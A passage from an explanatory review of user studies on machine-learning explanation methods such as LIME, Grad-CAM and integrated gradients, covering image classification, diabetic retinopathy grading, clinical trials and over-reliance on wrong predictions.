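The study had no group that repeated the test without explanations. Practice is still unlikely to explain LIME's result, because it should have improved accuracy with every method, and several methods barely changed it. Chance is harder to rule out, because Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and dataset. LIME's result on census records had a p-value of 0.014, but if no explanation had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time.

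One failure shows why the text task was hard. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. LIME's explanation gave each of the three original words a weight below 0.04, while the linear model's constant term was 0.91, so a student would reasonably have expected the rating to stay positive. LIME's weights may still have been correct, because they estimate the effect of deleting a word, and the rating may have changed because "devoid" was added.

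Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale of 1 to 7. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, 5.4 on census records and 4.8 on reviews, although it made almost no difference to how often students were right on reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to be right after seeing an explanation they rated highly.

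### Judging whether an image classifier is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether an image network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

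| Additional information | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images with the same label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the network's score highest. On ImageNet, neither attribution method was significantly better than the heatmap that ignored the classifier. One reason is that heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. The similar training images let people make comparisons, so if the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, they could see that real lorikeets looked different.

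Nguyen and colleagues planned to include integrated gradients but dropped it after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful. They also cite an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which integrated gradients heatmaps did not significantly improve people's estimates of age from photographs of faces.

Among 11 machine-learning researchers who judged ImageNet pictures, the five who used Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0% and the six who used similar images averaged 76.7%. These groups are small, but the other participants also did better with similar images.

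### Eye doctors and integrated gradients

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct medical test of integrated gradients. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes. They worked without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the predicted grades and a heatmap. The table shows how well they detected moderate or worse disease.

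| Assistance | Share of diseased eyes detected | Share of other eyes correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from the predicted grades. Sayres and colleagues found that, for most cases, adding the heatmap was only as effective as showing the grades alone. Over the full five-point scale, grades with heatmaps made doctors more accurate on patients with the disease but less accurate on patients without it. One possible reason for the drop is that a heatmap draws attention to some part of the retina even when there is no disease.

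*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's announcement of the study, presented it as evidence that explanations can make doctors more accurate and confident. However, both of its example cases compare doctors who had no help with doctors who saw only the predicted grades, without a heatmap. In one case, two of the three unaided doctors missed sight-threatening disease, while all three who saw the grades caught it.

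### Recent trials in medicine

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Six studies included LIME, six included integrated gradients, and 20 included Grad-CAM. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. However, the reviewers rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median number of clinicians per study was ten.

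The count of 23 also overstates what explanations contributed, because it includes gains from the predictions themselves. For example, the review counts a 2024 study by Jin and others in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that doctors changed after seeing them became worse.

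Trials from 2025 and 2026 have mixed results:

- Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), as Ud Din and colleagues report, gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location. More detail made the clinicians less accurate than the simplest version did, and had no significant effect on their trust.
- Liu and others (2025), also in that review, used Grad-CAM with a system that grades narrowing of the carotid artery from ultrasound video. Diagnosis improved significantly at three centres.
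- *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested clinical geneticists with DeepLIFT maps of patients' faces and separate scores for each facial region. The participants did not seem to distinguish the two kinds of explanation, and used their names interchangeably.
- Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, had 4,302 online workers classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. They randomly assigned workers to see no AI output, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and found that explanations improved performance.
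- *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 scans.

The lung cancer result is weaker than it looks. The radiologists always read each scan first without the heatmap and then with it, so the second look could explain some of the improvement. They may also have inferred the model's prediction from a heatmap centred on a nodule, in which case the prediction would have helped even if the heatmap was a poor explanation.

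Carlile and others (2020) ran the only trial in the review that put heatmaps into routine emergency care. They found that 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses when they saw a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps. Such tests are still rare. None of the 20 studies covered in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) tested whether explanations influenced decisions.

### Following wrong predictions

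Explanations can improve average accuracy without helping people spot mistakes. Suppose people accept or reject a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, and an explanation makes them d percentage points more likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right a fraction a of the time, they gain a × d points from accepting more correct answers and lose (1 − a) × d from accepting more wrong ones. Their accuracy therefore changes by

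d × (2a − 1)

If a model is right 75% of the time, a 10-point rise in how often people accept its predictions raises their accuracy by 5 points, but if it is right a third of the time, the same rise lowers their accuracy by about 3 points. Readers can't distinguish this effect from better judgement if a study reports only average accuracy.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Plain-language explanations, rather than attributions, improved people's decisions, but did so by making them follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

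The same effect may explain why showing people similar training images lowered their accuracy in the dog-breed experiment from 61.7% to 57.2%. Only a third of the pictures had correct labels, and with most kinds of explanation, people tended to accept more labels. But when Nguyen and colleagues left out the deliberately altered pictures and weighted the rest to match how often the network is right in practice, the people who saw similar images were the most accurate, at 82.9%.

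Studies of clinicians also suggest that attributions do little to stop them from following wrong predictions. In a review, Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested this, of which two reported a benefit and two reported harm. In one of the studies that reported harm, by Bergomi and others (2025), ten clinicians used several kinds of explanation, including SHAP, and followed the model 86% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues report this figure in one place for deliberately wrong predictions and in another for all predictions. It would be much less worrying if it covered all predictions, since people should usually follow an accurate model.

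A larger experiment, by Rezazade Mehrizi and others in 2023, collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so the experiment tested how doctors respond to heatmaps, not how faithful any method is. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and others (2024), doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

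Mishra and colleagues cite an exception, an experiment in which feature-importance explanations led people to adopt more correct advice without making them less likely to override incorrect advice. The two studies in which clinicians benefited changed the format, one by giving evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar past cases. Accepting more advice may also help people who trust a model too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on people and computers answering questions together, cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. However, a meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite found that AI assistance improved performance and that explanations did not improve it further.

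### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

If automatic scores predicted which explanations help people, researchers could avoid many expensive trials. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a box that people drew around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets. People often judged a label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

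These scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness, so their failure doesn't show that deletion tests would fail too. Basu and Chakraborty did use a faithfulness score, and found almost no correlation between it and how well explanations matched the words people chose as reasons. But an explanation can match people's reasons without helping them.

Simulating the user's task may work better. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a learning algorithm to do the forward simulation task from Hase and Bansal's experiment. The table compares the algorithm's accuracy after 16 training examples with people's accuracy on the census records. The Anchors method explains a prediction with an if-then rule.

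| Explanation | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 70.7% |

The order is the same, but with three conditions that would happen by chance one time in six. The people's results also had margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so their order is uncertain. An algorithm can show whether an explanation contains information that helps with a task, but people may not use that information. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the people whom Adebayo and colleagues asked to find faults in models relied heavily on the predicted labels instead of the attribution maps.

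### Explanations as leads to check

The best results come from tasks in which people can check what an explanation suggests. For example, LIME highlighted the word "Posting", and a count of the training examples supported this lead. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that other researchers had published classifiers for this dataset that would not generalise either. LIME also revealed something that people had missed in an earlier study by Groce and others, in which they looked at many of the mistakes on the same data without noticing its serious problems.

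By deleting words, the crowd workers were also guessing that those words would not help classify other texts. Measuring accuracy on the web pages tested these guesses without using LIME and could have revealed a bad one. A bad suggestion would have wasted a few minutes and one retraining of the classifier. The flaw in the chemistry network was similarly easy to confirm.

A doctor with one scan and one heatmap has fewer ways to check. They can look again at the highlighted area, but usually can't alter the scan and rerun the model, or learn the true diagnosis before deciding.

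Developers can test more, but they still depend on the explanation for ideas about what to test. A developer who suspects that a classifier uses snow to identify wolves can collect pictures of huskies in snow and wolves on grass and see how the classifier labels them. If the explanations never highlight the snow, the developer may not think to run that test.
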